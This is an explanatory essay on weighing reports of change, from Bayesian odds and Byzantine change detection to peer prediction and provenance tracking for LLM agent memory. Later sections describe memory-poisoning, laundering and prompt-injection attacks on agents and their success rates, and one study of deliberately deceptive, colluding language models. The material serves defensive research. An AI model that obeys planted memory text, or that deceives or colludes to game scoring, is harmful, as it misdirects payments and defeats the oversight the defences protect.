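Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of suppliers change accounts in a given period, and 90% of those send a notice. False notices, sent by mistake or by a thief, arrive for 2% of the suppliers that don't change accounts. Out of 10,000 suppliers, 100 change accounts and 90 of them send a notice, while there are 198 false notices about the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 288 notices, or 31%, are true. False notices are rare for any one supplier, but they outnumber true ones because so few suppliers change accounts.

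The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | change) / P(report | no change)

The odds before the report are 1 to 99, and the last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.90/0.02 = 45. The odds after the report are therefore 45 to 99, which again gives a probability of 31%. The starting odds matter as much as the report. If a bank closed and 5% of suppliers had to move their accounts, the same notice would be 70% likely to be true, and an assistant that still assumed 1% would reject too many real changes.

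A second, independent report with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 45 again, which makes the change 95% likely. "Independent" means that if the first report is false, the second is no more likely to be false than it would otherwise be. A forwarded copy of the first email is not independent. It would look the same whether the original was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 31%.

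Many pairs of reports fall between these extremes. An independent second report would support 81 of the 90 true notices and about 4 of the 198 false ones. Suppose that one false notice in ten comes with a second from the same source, such as a thief who controls two mailboxes. There would then be about 23 false pairs, and two reports would make the change only 78% likely. If those thieves could forge any number of supporting messages, no amount of this kind of support could raise the probability above 82%.

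### Adding the costs

Let p be the probability that the change is real. Say a false update costs 10 units and a missed update costs 1. Updating then costs 10(1 − p) on average, and keeping the old account costs p. Updating is cheaper only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. In general, a system should update when

p > cost of a false update / (cost of a false update + cost of a missed update)

| Independent reports | Probability of a real change | Cheaper choice | Average cost of that choice |
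|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Keep the old account | 0.01 |
| 1 | 31% | Keep the old account | 0.31 |
| 2 | 95% | Update | 0.47 |
| 3 | 99.9% | Update | 0.01 |

The last column also gives the most a check could be worth, because a perfect check would reduce the cost to zero. A check is worth up to 0.31 after one report and up to 0.47 after two. It can be worth more after two, even though the assistant is far more confident by then, because the assistant now switches accounts, and wrongly switching costs 10 while wrongly keeping the old account costs 1. If a unit is $1,000, calling the supplier after the second report is worthwhile as long as the call costs less than about $470. A check is worth most at the 91% threshold, where switching and keeping the old account are equally bad.

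For other systems, missing a real change does more harm than accepting a false report. If a navigation app accepts a driver's false report that a bridge has collapsed, it sends people on a short detour, but if it ignores a true one, it may send them towards the gap. If a missed update is ten times as harmful as a false one, the threshold falls to 9%, and one report as reliable as the supplier's email would be enough.

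### When a liar knows the rule

The calculation assumes that the rate of false reports stays the same whatever threshold the assistant uses, but a thief who finds out that the assistant acts on two reports will send two.

A few forged pairs can make the rule unreliable. The 81 true pairs justify an update only if there are no more than 8 false pairs, and about 4 arise by chance. If thieves forged pairs for five more of the 9,900 unchanged suppliers, the probability that a reported change was real would drop below 91%. If they forged pairs for 1% of those suppliers, it would drop to 44%. The assistant would then have to stop acting on two reports, so 81 suppliers with honest, confirmed notices would still be paid at their old accounts.

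Requiring three reports stops helping once thieves learn to send that many. If forged reports became as common for unchanged suppliers as honest ones are for changed suppliers, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability of a real change would return to 1%, its value before any reports arrived. A report keeps its value only if it is harder to produce when it is false, for instance because the sender would need access to something a thief doesn't have.

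### Adding up evidence over time

Some changes leave traces with many people over days or weeks. For example, if many customers of the same invoice vendor pay one supplier, each of them can report whether its payments are going through. A standard way to combine such a stream of evidence is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total W:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log(g(x_t)/f(x_t)))

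Here x_t is the latest observation, f(x_t) is its probability if nothing has changed, and g(x_t) is its probability if the change has happened. CUSUM raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

Suppose 2% of payments normally bounce, and 90% bounce once the supplier has closed its account. Each bounce adds log 45, or 3.8, to the total, and each successful payment subtracts 2.3. With a threshold of 7, two bounces in a row bring the total from 0 to 7.6 and set off the alarm. A bounce, a success and another bounce bring it to only 5.3. The total can't fall below zero, so five years of successful payments don't delay the alarm, whereas the drift detector DDM reacts more slowly as its history grows.

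A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real ones slower. CUSUM's great advantage is that the two don't grow at the same pace. If γ is the average time to a false alarm and I is the average amount that one observation adds to W after a real change, the delay is roughly

delay ≈ log γ / I

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed number of observations to the delay in detecting a change. If several honest reporters all see the change, a system can pool their evidence and divide the delay by the number of reporters.

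### One liar among many reporters

Bayraktar and Lai (2013) proved in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* that pooling works badly if even one reporter lies. They studied sensors, but the attacker in their model can take over a sensor and send anything, so the mathematics also applies to dishonest reporters. Engineers call such faults Byzantine, after a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors.

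In the paper's example, the attacker sends a signal that keeps rising whether or not anything has changed, so the pooled total soon crosses any ordinary threshold. To keep false alarms rare, an engineer has to set the threshold so high that real changes also take very long to reach it. The delay then grows in proportion to γ, the average time to a false alarm, instead of log γ. The paper's bounds imply that the delay is more than a third of γ, so a system that allows one false alarm in 1,000 days would need over 333 days to detect a real change.

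The proposed remedy is to run a separate CUSUM for each reporter, ignore the first alarm and act on the second. One liar can't supply both alarms, and the delay again grows only with log γ. If up to M of K reporters may lie, the system waits for M + 1 alarms, so at least one must come from an honest reporter. Liars can also stay silent to block a true alarm, so there must be at least M + 1 honest reporters to supply all the alarms themselves. K must therefore be at least 2M + 1.

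With ten reporters and up to four liars, for example, the system waits for five alarms, which the six honest reporters can supply. But this works only if at least five of them notice the change. If two of the six haven't paid the supplier since it moved, only four can raise the alarm, and the liars can make the system miss the update by staying silent.

The rule can still cause a false alarm, because four liars and one honest reporter who makes a mistake are enough to reach five reports. In *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016) account for this by setting each reporter's threshold high enough that even the first honest mistake is rare.

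### How much each liar costs

Waiting for M + 1 alarms makes poor use of a large group. When false alarms are very rare, the delay is about log γ / I however many honest reporters there are. Fellouris and colleagues therefore proposed another rule, which ranks the reporters' CUSUM totals, drops the M highest and adds up the rest. Liars who exaggerate end up among the totals it drops. If they report nothing, their totals stay at zero, and the rule drops M honest totals instead. With H honest reporters who see the change, the worst-case delay is about

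log γ / ((H − M) · I)

In simulations, this rule was faster than waiting for the second alarm when there were one liar and five honest reporters, but slower than waiting for the third alarm when there were two liars and three honest reporters. Fellouris and colleagues proved that counting alarms is the better rule whenever the honest reporters outnumber the liars by exactly one.

They suspected that no rule could improve on this delay when false alarms are very rare, and *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Huang, Huang and Lin, 2019) proved it. The proof uses an attack in which the liars send data that look changed before the change and normal after it. Each liar's data cancel out those of one honest reporter, and the system can't tell which of the two is honest. The table shows the result for ten reporters when every honest one sees the change.

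| Liars among ten reporters | Honest reporters left after cancelling | Delay compared with no liars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 2 | 5 times |
| 5 | 0 | No guarantee of detection |

The 2019 proof also shows that each reporter can send a yes-or-no signal instead of its full data and the system can still achieve the best possible delay, again in the limit of very rare false alarms.

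### Fake accounts and shared sources

All these results require a known upper limit on the number of liars. Bayraktar and Lai analysed one liar and said that their method extends to more if the limit is known and below half. In the 2016 paper, users set M from what they know about each sensor's quality, and the 2019 paper assumes that the system already has M. The papers also assume that monitoring begins in a normal state. *On hypoellipticity of degenerate operators in testing and detection problems* (2025) relaxes that assumption for two sources, either of which may look changed from the start.

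A known limit makes sense for sensors, because an engineer installed them and an attacker has to break into each one. It makes much less sense for free accounts. If ten honest people use a reporting form and one person opens ten fake accounts, half of the reporters are false and no rule based on counting alarms can be safe. Opening an eleventh account takes that person a few minutes. The spammers who marked their own mail "not spam" and the Los Angeles residents who filed identical traffic reports were both trying to make it look as if many people agreed.

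Setting M high as a precaution can make a system miss real changes. A system that allows for four liars among ten reporters needs five alarms before it changes, even if everyone is honest, so it would ignore a true change that only three people had noticed.

The second assumption is that honest reporters make their mistakes independently. The antivirus companies that copied one another violated this assumption, even though none of them had to lie. A system that trusted any verdict shared by six of them would have blocked the harmless test files, even though requiring six matching verdicts would have seemed to protect it against five liars.

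It is therefore safer to count independent sources than reporters. Bayraktar and Lai also proposed a version of their rule that divides sensors into three groups, runs one CUSUM for each group and acts when two groups raise an alarm. They grouped the sensors to speed up detection. But if an engineer put accounts that share an internet address, or companies that use the same data feed, into a single group, their shared error would produce only one alarm. Honest colleagues in one office would also count as a single source, however, so a true report from them would need support from elsewhere.

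A system can withstand even a majority of liars if its operator checks some answers personally. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers people who rate the quality of many items, such as essays. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a large cluster. If a tenth of the raters are reliable, there can be at most ten separate clusters of that size. The operator rates a few randomly chosen items and keeps the cluster that agrees best with those ratings.

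The operator needs its own ratings when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. An adversary could create a group of raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones except that they shuffle which items they praise, and the two groups' ratings alone would not show which group is honest.

Fake accounts are a problem for this method too. The operator's workload hardly depends on the share of reliable raters, α, but the number of ratings needed from each rater grows with the cube of 1/α. If fake accounts reduce α from 50% to 5%, the guarantee requires about 1,000 times as many ratings from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues think this number could probably be lower. The method also depends on people who rate many items, whereas a supplier may report a new bank account once in ten years.

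### Scoring reporters against the truth

If a system eventually learns whether something changed, it can score the reports it received. Under a common scoring rule, a reporter who gives a probability p that something has changed receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if it has and p² if it hasn't. Someone who believes that a change is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting certainty. Reporters minimize their expected penalty by giving the probability they believe, whatever other people report.

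Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, concludes that scoring people against the truth, where it is available, is better than scoring them against one another. The truth need not always be available, because even a small chance that someone will check a given answer makes honesty the best policy for a reporter who cares only about the average score.

Lehmann points out that the usual theory assumes reporters have no interest in what the recipient does with their information. People who do care about the decision have an additional reason to lie, and they need different incentives. A bad score doesn't matter to a thief who already has the money and can open another account, so scores are better at improving the work of careless reporters than at stopping thieves.

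Past scores can still show whom to believe, but a useful record takes a long time to build. In the supplier example, the assistant should act on a single notice only if no more than 9% of such notices are false. To be 95% sure of that from one supplier's record alone, it would need to check about 32 notices in a row and find all of them true. Few suppliers will ever change banks that often. A long record also gives others a reason to steal it, and a patient liar can build one by telling the truth about things that don't matter.

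Some systems score reporters against the group's decision because they never learn the truth. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a method that counts how often each sensor disagrees with the final decision and discards those that deviate too much. The method is reliable only while an attacker controls no more than half the sensors. It could also penalise the first reporter to notice a real change, who disagrees with the others because they haven't seen it yet.

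### Rewarding agreement when nobody knows the truth

Paying people whenever they agree gives them a reason to guess the popular answer. In Lehmann's example, a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph but expects others not to will earn more by writing just "lynx". Similarly, a reporter who gets a point for every match could say without checking that no supplier has changed banks, and match the others nearly every time.

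Peer prediction tries to solve this by rewarding agreement according to how informative it is. One version gives a reporter the score

log( P(other person's answer | your answer) / P(other person's answer) )

In the supplier example, two honest and independent reporters who both say "changed" score 2.33 each, because that answer is rare. If both say "unchanged", they each score 0.008, and if they disagree, they each score −0.32. A reporter who has learned of a change can expect to score 0.46 by reporting it and −0.09 by hiding it. A reporter who has heard of no change can also expect a higher score by being honest.

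Nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else tells the truth. But *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that other arrangements are stable too. If the scoring probabilities are fixed in advance, two people who agree to always say "changed" will score 2.33 every time, whereas honest reporters average about 0.014.

Designers can close that loophole by calculating the probabilities from the answers themselves. Agreeing on an answer that everyone always gives then scores zero. But the two could still agree to say "changed" whenever the supplier's account number ends in an odd digit. Half of their answers would be "changed", they would always agree, and each would score log 2, or 0.69. That is nearly 50 times the average score for honest answers, even though their answers contain no information about who has moved banks.

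Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem is general. A scheme that uses only the reporters' answers, without advance information about how those answers should be distributed, cannot guarantee that people do best by reporting honestly when they also share an irrelevant signal that is easy to observe. In the paper's main example, students who grade one another's essays can agree on marks by glancing at the length or the grammar. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, designed rewards for cases in which some or all reporters collude, but for a more restricted setting in which the designer can exploit what honest reporters believe about one another.

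Experiments with people give little reason for confidence. In the first test of peer prediction, which Lehmann reviews, paid online workers soon coordinated on false answers that earned more. Workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The test made cheating unusually easy because people played the same simple game many times. Honesty also took no effort, so a flat fee might do worse on harder tasks. Lehmann reviews more than 25 schemes of this general kind and doesn't yet recommend them for practical use, because the evidence is weak and most are too complicated for participants to understand.

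AI systems might follow such incentives more closely than people do. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to score language models. A separate "expert" model estimated how likely one model's answer was, before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model earned points if its answer improved the estimate.

Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with eight billion weights to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used to score the answers had only 135 million weights and did not have the right answers. A small expert often worked better than a large one. The researchers suggest that an expert too weak to solve a question relies more on the answer it reads,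 so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score.

The proof covers a model that deceives on its own, but not several that collude. In one test with four copies of the same model, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest ones still scored higher in most cases, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

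The method also worked much better for reasoning than for facts. Across mathematical subjects, the correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so less accurate models tended to score higher. A supplier's new account number is a fact that reasoning can't reveal, so it is a poor candidate for this method.

Gao and colleagues found that occasional checks against the truth work better alone than combined with peer prediction. In their simpler scheme, a trusted person grades a few of the essays, and a student earns a reward for matching those grades. Students receive a fixed reward for the other essays. This scheme needed fewer checks to make honesty the best choice than any suitable peer-prediction scheme the researchers knew of.

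For example, suppose that grading an essay carefully takes a student effort worth 1 point, and that a careful grade earns 10 points more than a careless one if someone checks it. If the reward for grading an unchecked essay is fixed, checking 10% of the essays is enough to make care worthwhile. Now suppose that peer prediction gives students 2 points more for copying the class's shortcut than for grading carefully whenever nobody checks. The checks then have to outweigh that bonus as well as the effort, so the teacher would need to check 25%.

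## What does knowing where a report came from achieve?

A thief can copy the wording of an honest notice and send as many supporting messages as a rule requires, but he may not be able to send them from the supplier's own systems. The invoice assistant can therefore check a notice's provenance, the record of who or what it came from and how it arrived. This makes false reports harder to send, but it doesn't show that a report is true.

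Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, proved why a system needs something besides the text. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a record from a legitimate source, and p_A the probability that it accepts an attacker's forgery. If the system sees only text, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how different legitimate and forged texts are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a forgery copies the usual format and contains the usual kind of values, the distance is 0, and the system must accept forgeries exactly as often as honest records.

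### Origin, route and integrity

Provenance can show who sent a message (its origin), which systems handled it on the way (its route) and whether anyone altered it (its integrity).

A digital signature lets a recipient check where the notice came from and whether anyone has changed it. The supplier's software uses a secret key to calculate a tag from the exact text of the notice, and anyone with the matching public key can check the tag. If somebody changes one digit of the account number, the check fails. A chain-of-custody record shows the route the notice took. Each system that receives, copies or rewrites the notice adds an entry, which includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so a later change to an old entry is easy to detect.

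Fei and colleagues built a small custody record for conversations with AI agents. It tags each user message on arrival, fixes the order of the messages and counts them. They proved that all three steps are necessary. Without tags, an attacker could forge a message from the user. Without a fixed order, the attacker could replay an old message, such as a request to pay an account that has since closed. Without the count, the attacker could leave out a later message, such as a cancellation.

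Knowing where a notice came from does not show that the account number in it is right. A signature is valid even if the supplier's clerk typed the wrong number before signing, or if a thief signed with the supplier's stolen key. Conversely, an anonymous caller who warns that the key has been stolen may be telling the truth. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system built around provenance and defines trust in that system as provenance and authorisation, "not factual correctness".

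Signatures can still make a notice more likely to be true. In the earlier example of 90 true notices and 198 false ones, suppose every honest supplier signs and requiring a signature stops nine in ten false notices. About 20 false ones remain, so a signed notice is 82% likely to be true, up from 31% but still below the 91% threshold for an update. If half the honest suppliers never sign, an assistant that ignores unsigned notices also misses 45 real changes.

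### Confident wording is easy to fake

Some systems judge a source by how sure it sounds. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested this with Nous, an experimental memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. Nous uses a language model to estimate each report's reliability, between 0 and 1, from its wording, so "I think" lowers the estimate and "confirmed" raises it.

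This works when confident people tend to be right. Singh wrote 60 scenarios in which people made conflicting statements about a fact. In the four types of scenario where confidence was a good guide, Nous always found the current value. A memory that kept only the latest statement was right 67% of the time, and a language model that read every statement was right 90% of the time. In the fifth type, the false statements sounded confident and the true ones sounded hesitant, and Nous was wrong every time.

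If a system scores a report's reliability from its text, whoever controls the text controls the score, and a liar can choose to sound confident. Singh wrote false claims in the style of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and they received an average reliability score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hesitant versions. Singh wrote both the claims and the scoring system, so this result doesn't show how well any commercial product would resist such claims.

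Singh's remedy is to cap reliability by channel:

r = min(reliability of the channel, reliability of the wording)

Hesitant wording can still lower a report's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's limit. In simulations, four trusted reports first established a true value. An attacker then sent false reports through a channel with a limit of 0.2. The table shows how often the memory ended up with the false value, with 400 trials per entry.

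| How the memory chooses a value | 1 false report | 3 false reports | 10 false reports | 50 false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most common value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the attacker's channel the same cap as the trusted one, the attack succeeded every time. The protection therefore came from the cap, not from using probabilities.

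### Why the cap must stay near one half

Suppose a fact has two possible values. A report with reliability r is right with probability r and wrong with probability 1 − r, so it multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r). After k such reports, the odds have grown by

(r/(1 − r))^k

If each of the four trusted reports has a reliability of 0.9, together they multiply the odds of the true value by 9⁴, or 6,561. Fifty false reports, each given a reliability of 0.55, multiply the odds of the false value by about 22,800, which makes the false value more likely. At 0.54, the false reports multiply those odds by only about 3,000, so the true value stays ahead. This fits Singh's finding that the defence fails above roughly 0.55.

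When there are more false reports, each needs even less reliability. At a reliability of 0.51, 220 false reports are enough to outweigh the four trusted ones. No number of reports is enough at 0.5, because each one leaves the odds unchanged.

If the assistant assumes a channel's reliability is below 0.5, it treats each report as evidence against what the report claims. At 0.2, each report cuts the odds of the claimed value to a quarter of what they were. That is reasonable when most reports on the channel are lies. But if an honest supplier used the channel to announce a new account, the assistant would become more certain that the old account was still right.

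Singh measured this drawback by sending true corrections through a channel with a cap of 0.3. Accuracy averaged 54%, down from 100% without the cap. It was 88% with few conflicting reports and 21% with many. The cap causes missed updates in the same way that it prevents false ones, because it applies to every report from a distrusted channel, whether true or false. Ranking memories by source had a similar effect in Karunanidhi's tests.

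The limit of 0.5 also applies only when there are two possible values. With n possible values, Nous divides the remaining probability equally among the others, so each report multiplies its value's odds against any one alternative by r(n − 1)/(1 − r). A report then has no effect when r is 1/n. With six candidate account numbers, a report at 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.25, and enough such reports would make the number they give the most probable. A thief might therefore weaken the cap by first sending several invented account numbers. Singh's simulated attacker used only one false value.

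### How claims lose their source

A cap on each channel is useful only while the system knows which channel a claim came from. Laundering makes an untrusted claim appear trustworthy by passing it through a trusted intermediary. When Singh sent the false reports through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, the attack succeeded every time despite the cap. It failed again only when the tool's output kept the original source's low cap. Singh simulated this tracking of sources but did not build a system that could do it.

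An agent often makes an unverified report look reliable when it summarises what it has read. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied an agent that grants access to computer systems. Someone remarked in passing that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned every such remark into a confident statement of fact, while a simple store that kept the original words never did.

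The agents' decisions depended more on how confidently a claim was worded than on its source. They approved requests at the same rate whether the false claim that Alice was an administrator stood alone or came with a forged reference to a "system of record". They rejected most or all of the same requests when the memory said that she was "probably" an administrator.

An agent's memory can mislead it even when nobody has lied. In some of Kwon's sessions, Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session that never reached the memory. Both products still stored the old role as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted about 70% of her requests. The test was small, with 16 requests for each product, but it shows how a summary can make a missed update harder to notice, because the stored fact no longer carries any sign of doubt or age.

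*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the user stated a fact in one conversation, while the same fact came only from a tool or from the assistant in the other. The test combined seven ways of writing memories with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim gained more authority than its source justified. The exception stored none of the claims from unauthorised sources.

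On average, 17.8% of those claims gained authority, 8.2% kept the right status and 74.0% never entered memory. An agent can therefore have a low rate of laundering because it forgets a lot, even if it doesn't keep track of sources.

Summaries of long conversations are another route. When a conversation becomes too long for a model to read at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the summary appeared in the conversation as a message from the user.

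Some security software decides what an agent may do by reading the user's latest message. In one test, the user had already said which account should receive the rent, but an attacker's notice gave a different one. After compaction, the software allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 59% of cases when one model wrote the rules and 91% when another did. It never allowed the payment when it read only the user's own words.

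### Recording authority when a memory is written

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose a simple principle, which is that a summary may preserve information but must not raise its authority. If several sources support a claim, then

authority of the claim ≤ lowest authority among its sources

The software keeps the source of each memory in a separate record that the model can't edit. An agent can use a web page to answer a question, but it needs the user's recorded confirmation before it can make a payment. Writing "user-confirmed" on the page doesn't authorize a payment, because the software doesn't use the page's text to decide. In one set of tests, this protection reduced the share of attacks that worked from 93% to zero, provided the records were correct.

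*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) develops this principle into a full set of rules and proves what they guarantee. Louck considers laundering through the agent's own summaries, through trusted tools that repeat untrusted text, and through several planted statements that seem to confirm one another. Software outside the model records the origin of every memory when the agent writes it. A memory from an outside document can inform an answer but can't cause a payment, and the same limit applies to any summary or tool output derived from it.

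The restriction can be lifted only if two independent trusted sources support the value or the user authorises the exact action. Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same data. The user's authorisation works once, for one tool, one value and one amount.

In the supplier example, the assistant could store the new account number from the email but couldn't pay into it. A second email, or the assistant's own note about the first, wouldn't lift that restriction. The payment could go ahead if the company's supplier register and the bank both confirmed the number, or if an employee approved that payment.

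The table shows how often attacks worked against different defences, averaged over eight language models.

| How the defence decides | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Judges whether the content looks trustworthy | 0% | 68% |
| Follows links from a memory back to its sources | 0% | 47% |
| Louck's rules | 0% | 0% |

Louck's rules allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. The other legitimate actions all needed the user's confirmation. In another test, Louck removed the rule that lets trusted sources lift the restriction, which is how true news from outside can have an effect. Attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

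Tracking sources too coarsely can be nearly as bad as ignoring outside news. Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the authority of the least trusted source in the conversation. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorised ones, since almost every conversation contained something untrusted. Xu and colleagues try to avoid this by tracking each claim's sources separately.

### What the proofs cover

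Louck's proofs concern a small mathematical model with three memories, at most two sessions and a requirement for two trusted sources. A program checked every state that the model could reach and established the following:

- If a defence relies on a memory's content, or on links to its sources that rewriting can break, an attacker can get past it.
- Without a record of origin from the moment of writing, an untrusted memory can cause a harmful action.
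- With Louck's rules, none of the 3,270 reachable states lets an untrusted memory cause such an action without the required support.

The program also confirmed that no single step can break the safety property. Louck argues from this that the result holds for any number of memories and sessions, but made that last step of the argument by hand.

The guarantee assumes that the software labels each channel correctly, and that an attacker can't control the user's authorisation and hasn't taken over two independent trusted sources. In Louck's tests, attacks using one compromised source never succeeded. Attacks using two independent compromised sources succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring a third source reduced that to 0%. When the same organisation ran both compromised sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time against a check that simply counted sources, but never against a check that treated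 the two as one source.

Jiang and colleagues proved a related result for interactions of any length and checked the proof by computer. In PerMIT, every value that reaches a sensitive tool, such as one that sends money, is one the user either typed or approved exactly as shown. The theorem still holds if the user approves a false account number.

PerMIT also doesn't tie an approval to a purpose. Once a user approves an account number for the payment tool, the agent can use that number in the tool again without asking, even to pay a different supplier. Louck's single-use authorisation prevents this but requires more confirmations.

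Language models can take over the approvals. In tests of PerMIT, no attack got past the approving models, but with three of the agents tested, these models wrongly rejected 8% to 32% of the harmless values they examined.

### Showing labels and enforcing rules

A developer can show an agent where each memory came from and hope that it takes the source into account, or can have separate software block actions based on untrusted memories. Radhika Motwani compared these approaches in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, using six language models in a simulated office with 20 invented companies.

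Each run lasted 60 sessions. The user stated 20 details directly, such as a company's bank account, and another 15 true details appeared only in outside documents. Motwani also planted 30 harmful items in the documents. Ten contradicted something the user had said, ten supplied a detail the user had never given, and ten told the agent to send material to an outside address. The user made requests that depended on the same topics up to 40 sessions later. Each model faced 150 planted items over five runs.

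Motwani tested three arrangements. The first had no defence. The second showed the model a label on each memory marking it as trusted or untrusted, but nothing forced the model to use the labels. The third added software that prevented untrusted memories from starting an action and gave anything the user had stated priority over them. If a request needed an untrusted value, the software showed the user the value and its source and asked for confirmation.

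| Model | Attack success with no defence | With labels | With enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the difference came from what each model saved. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other five models together saved something from only 12% of those with blunt wording, such as an order to ignore earlier settings, but from 53% of those that plainly stated a new value. Saving less also kept out some true information. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine bank accounts that arrived in outside documents.

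Labels were almost enough for four models. When a request required action and only untrusted memories were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used those memories. Terra used them in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349.

Other tests of labels also gave mixed results. Zhan and colleagues found that correct labels cut unauthorised actions from 50.3% to 5.8%, or to 2.7% when the memory's text also named its source. But one of their seven models, GPT-5.4 mini, still took 33% of the unauthorised actions with labels alone. Kwon found a plain "unverified" tag unreliable. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory made every model refer every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct.

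Motwani concludes that the runtime should enforce the rules, because a developer can't know in advance whether a model will respect labels, and an update can change how it behaves. For the three models that never acted on untrusted memories, enforcement improved security by at most about one percentage point.

### The cost of enforcement

To measure the downside, Motwani ran the simulation again without any planted items. The next table shows the share of requests each model completed correctly without involving the user.

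| Model | No defence | With labels | With enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% |

All six models reached 86% with enforced rules because of how Motwani designed the simulation. Each run had 105 of these requests, and 15 of them (14%) were the first to need a particular true detail from an outside document. Each of those 15 required one exchange with the user, after which the software stored the detail as the user's own statement and didn't need to ask again. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, not on how often it uses them. A company that pays the same suppliers every month would face few questions after the first round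 of payments.

With labels alone, the cautious models repeated a question whenever merging trusted and untrusted notes had left the user's answer labelled as untrusted. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about a detail the user had already supplied. The enforced rules avoided this by keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart.

The 86% leaves out an important kind of missed update, because the true facts in the simulation never changed. Suppose an employee tells the assistant a supplier's account number in January, and the supplier really moves banks in June. The enforced rules put the employee's statement ahead of the supplier's notice. This protects against a thief posing as the supplier, but here the assistant would keep paying the old account until the employee corrected it. Labels alone would probably have the same effect, because in all 990 cases where a model could see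 both a trusted and an untrusted value and used one of them, it used the trusted one.

### Attackers who adapt

Motwani's planted texts came from fixed templates that nobody adjusted to get past the defences. Motwani notes that adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken prompt-injection defences that looked strong in tests with fixed attacks. The attack success rates without a defence and with labels are therefore minimum estimates. Better wording alone shouldn't defeat the enforced rules, because they depend on the channel the text came through. An attacker could still try to corrupt the labels or persuade the user.

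Two other papers tested attackers who knew the defence. Some of Louck's attackers added phrases such as "[Bank-confirmed]" to their text, which fooled a content-based detector in 12.9% of trials but never worked against Louck's rules. Fei and colleagues tried eight adaptive attacks on their custody record, including replaying old records through files that the agent could edit, and none succeeded. These results are encouraging, but the researchers designed both the attacks and the defences.

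### When people approve the wrong thing

Every successful attack on Llama under the enforced rules went through a user's approval. Motwani simulated a user who approved a false value one time in ten. When the user never approved one, no attack succeeded. When the user approved false values half the time, 15% of the planted items succeeded against Llama and 4% against Terra. The other four models stayed below 1%, because they seldom or never tried to use an untrusted value and so gave the user almost nothing to approve by mistake.

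Real people may make mistakes much more often than one time in ten. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one example, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent puts raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it. The recipient and the file name both look harmless.

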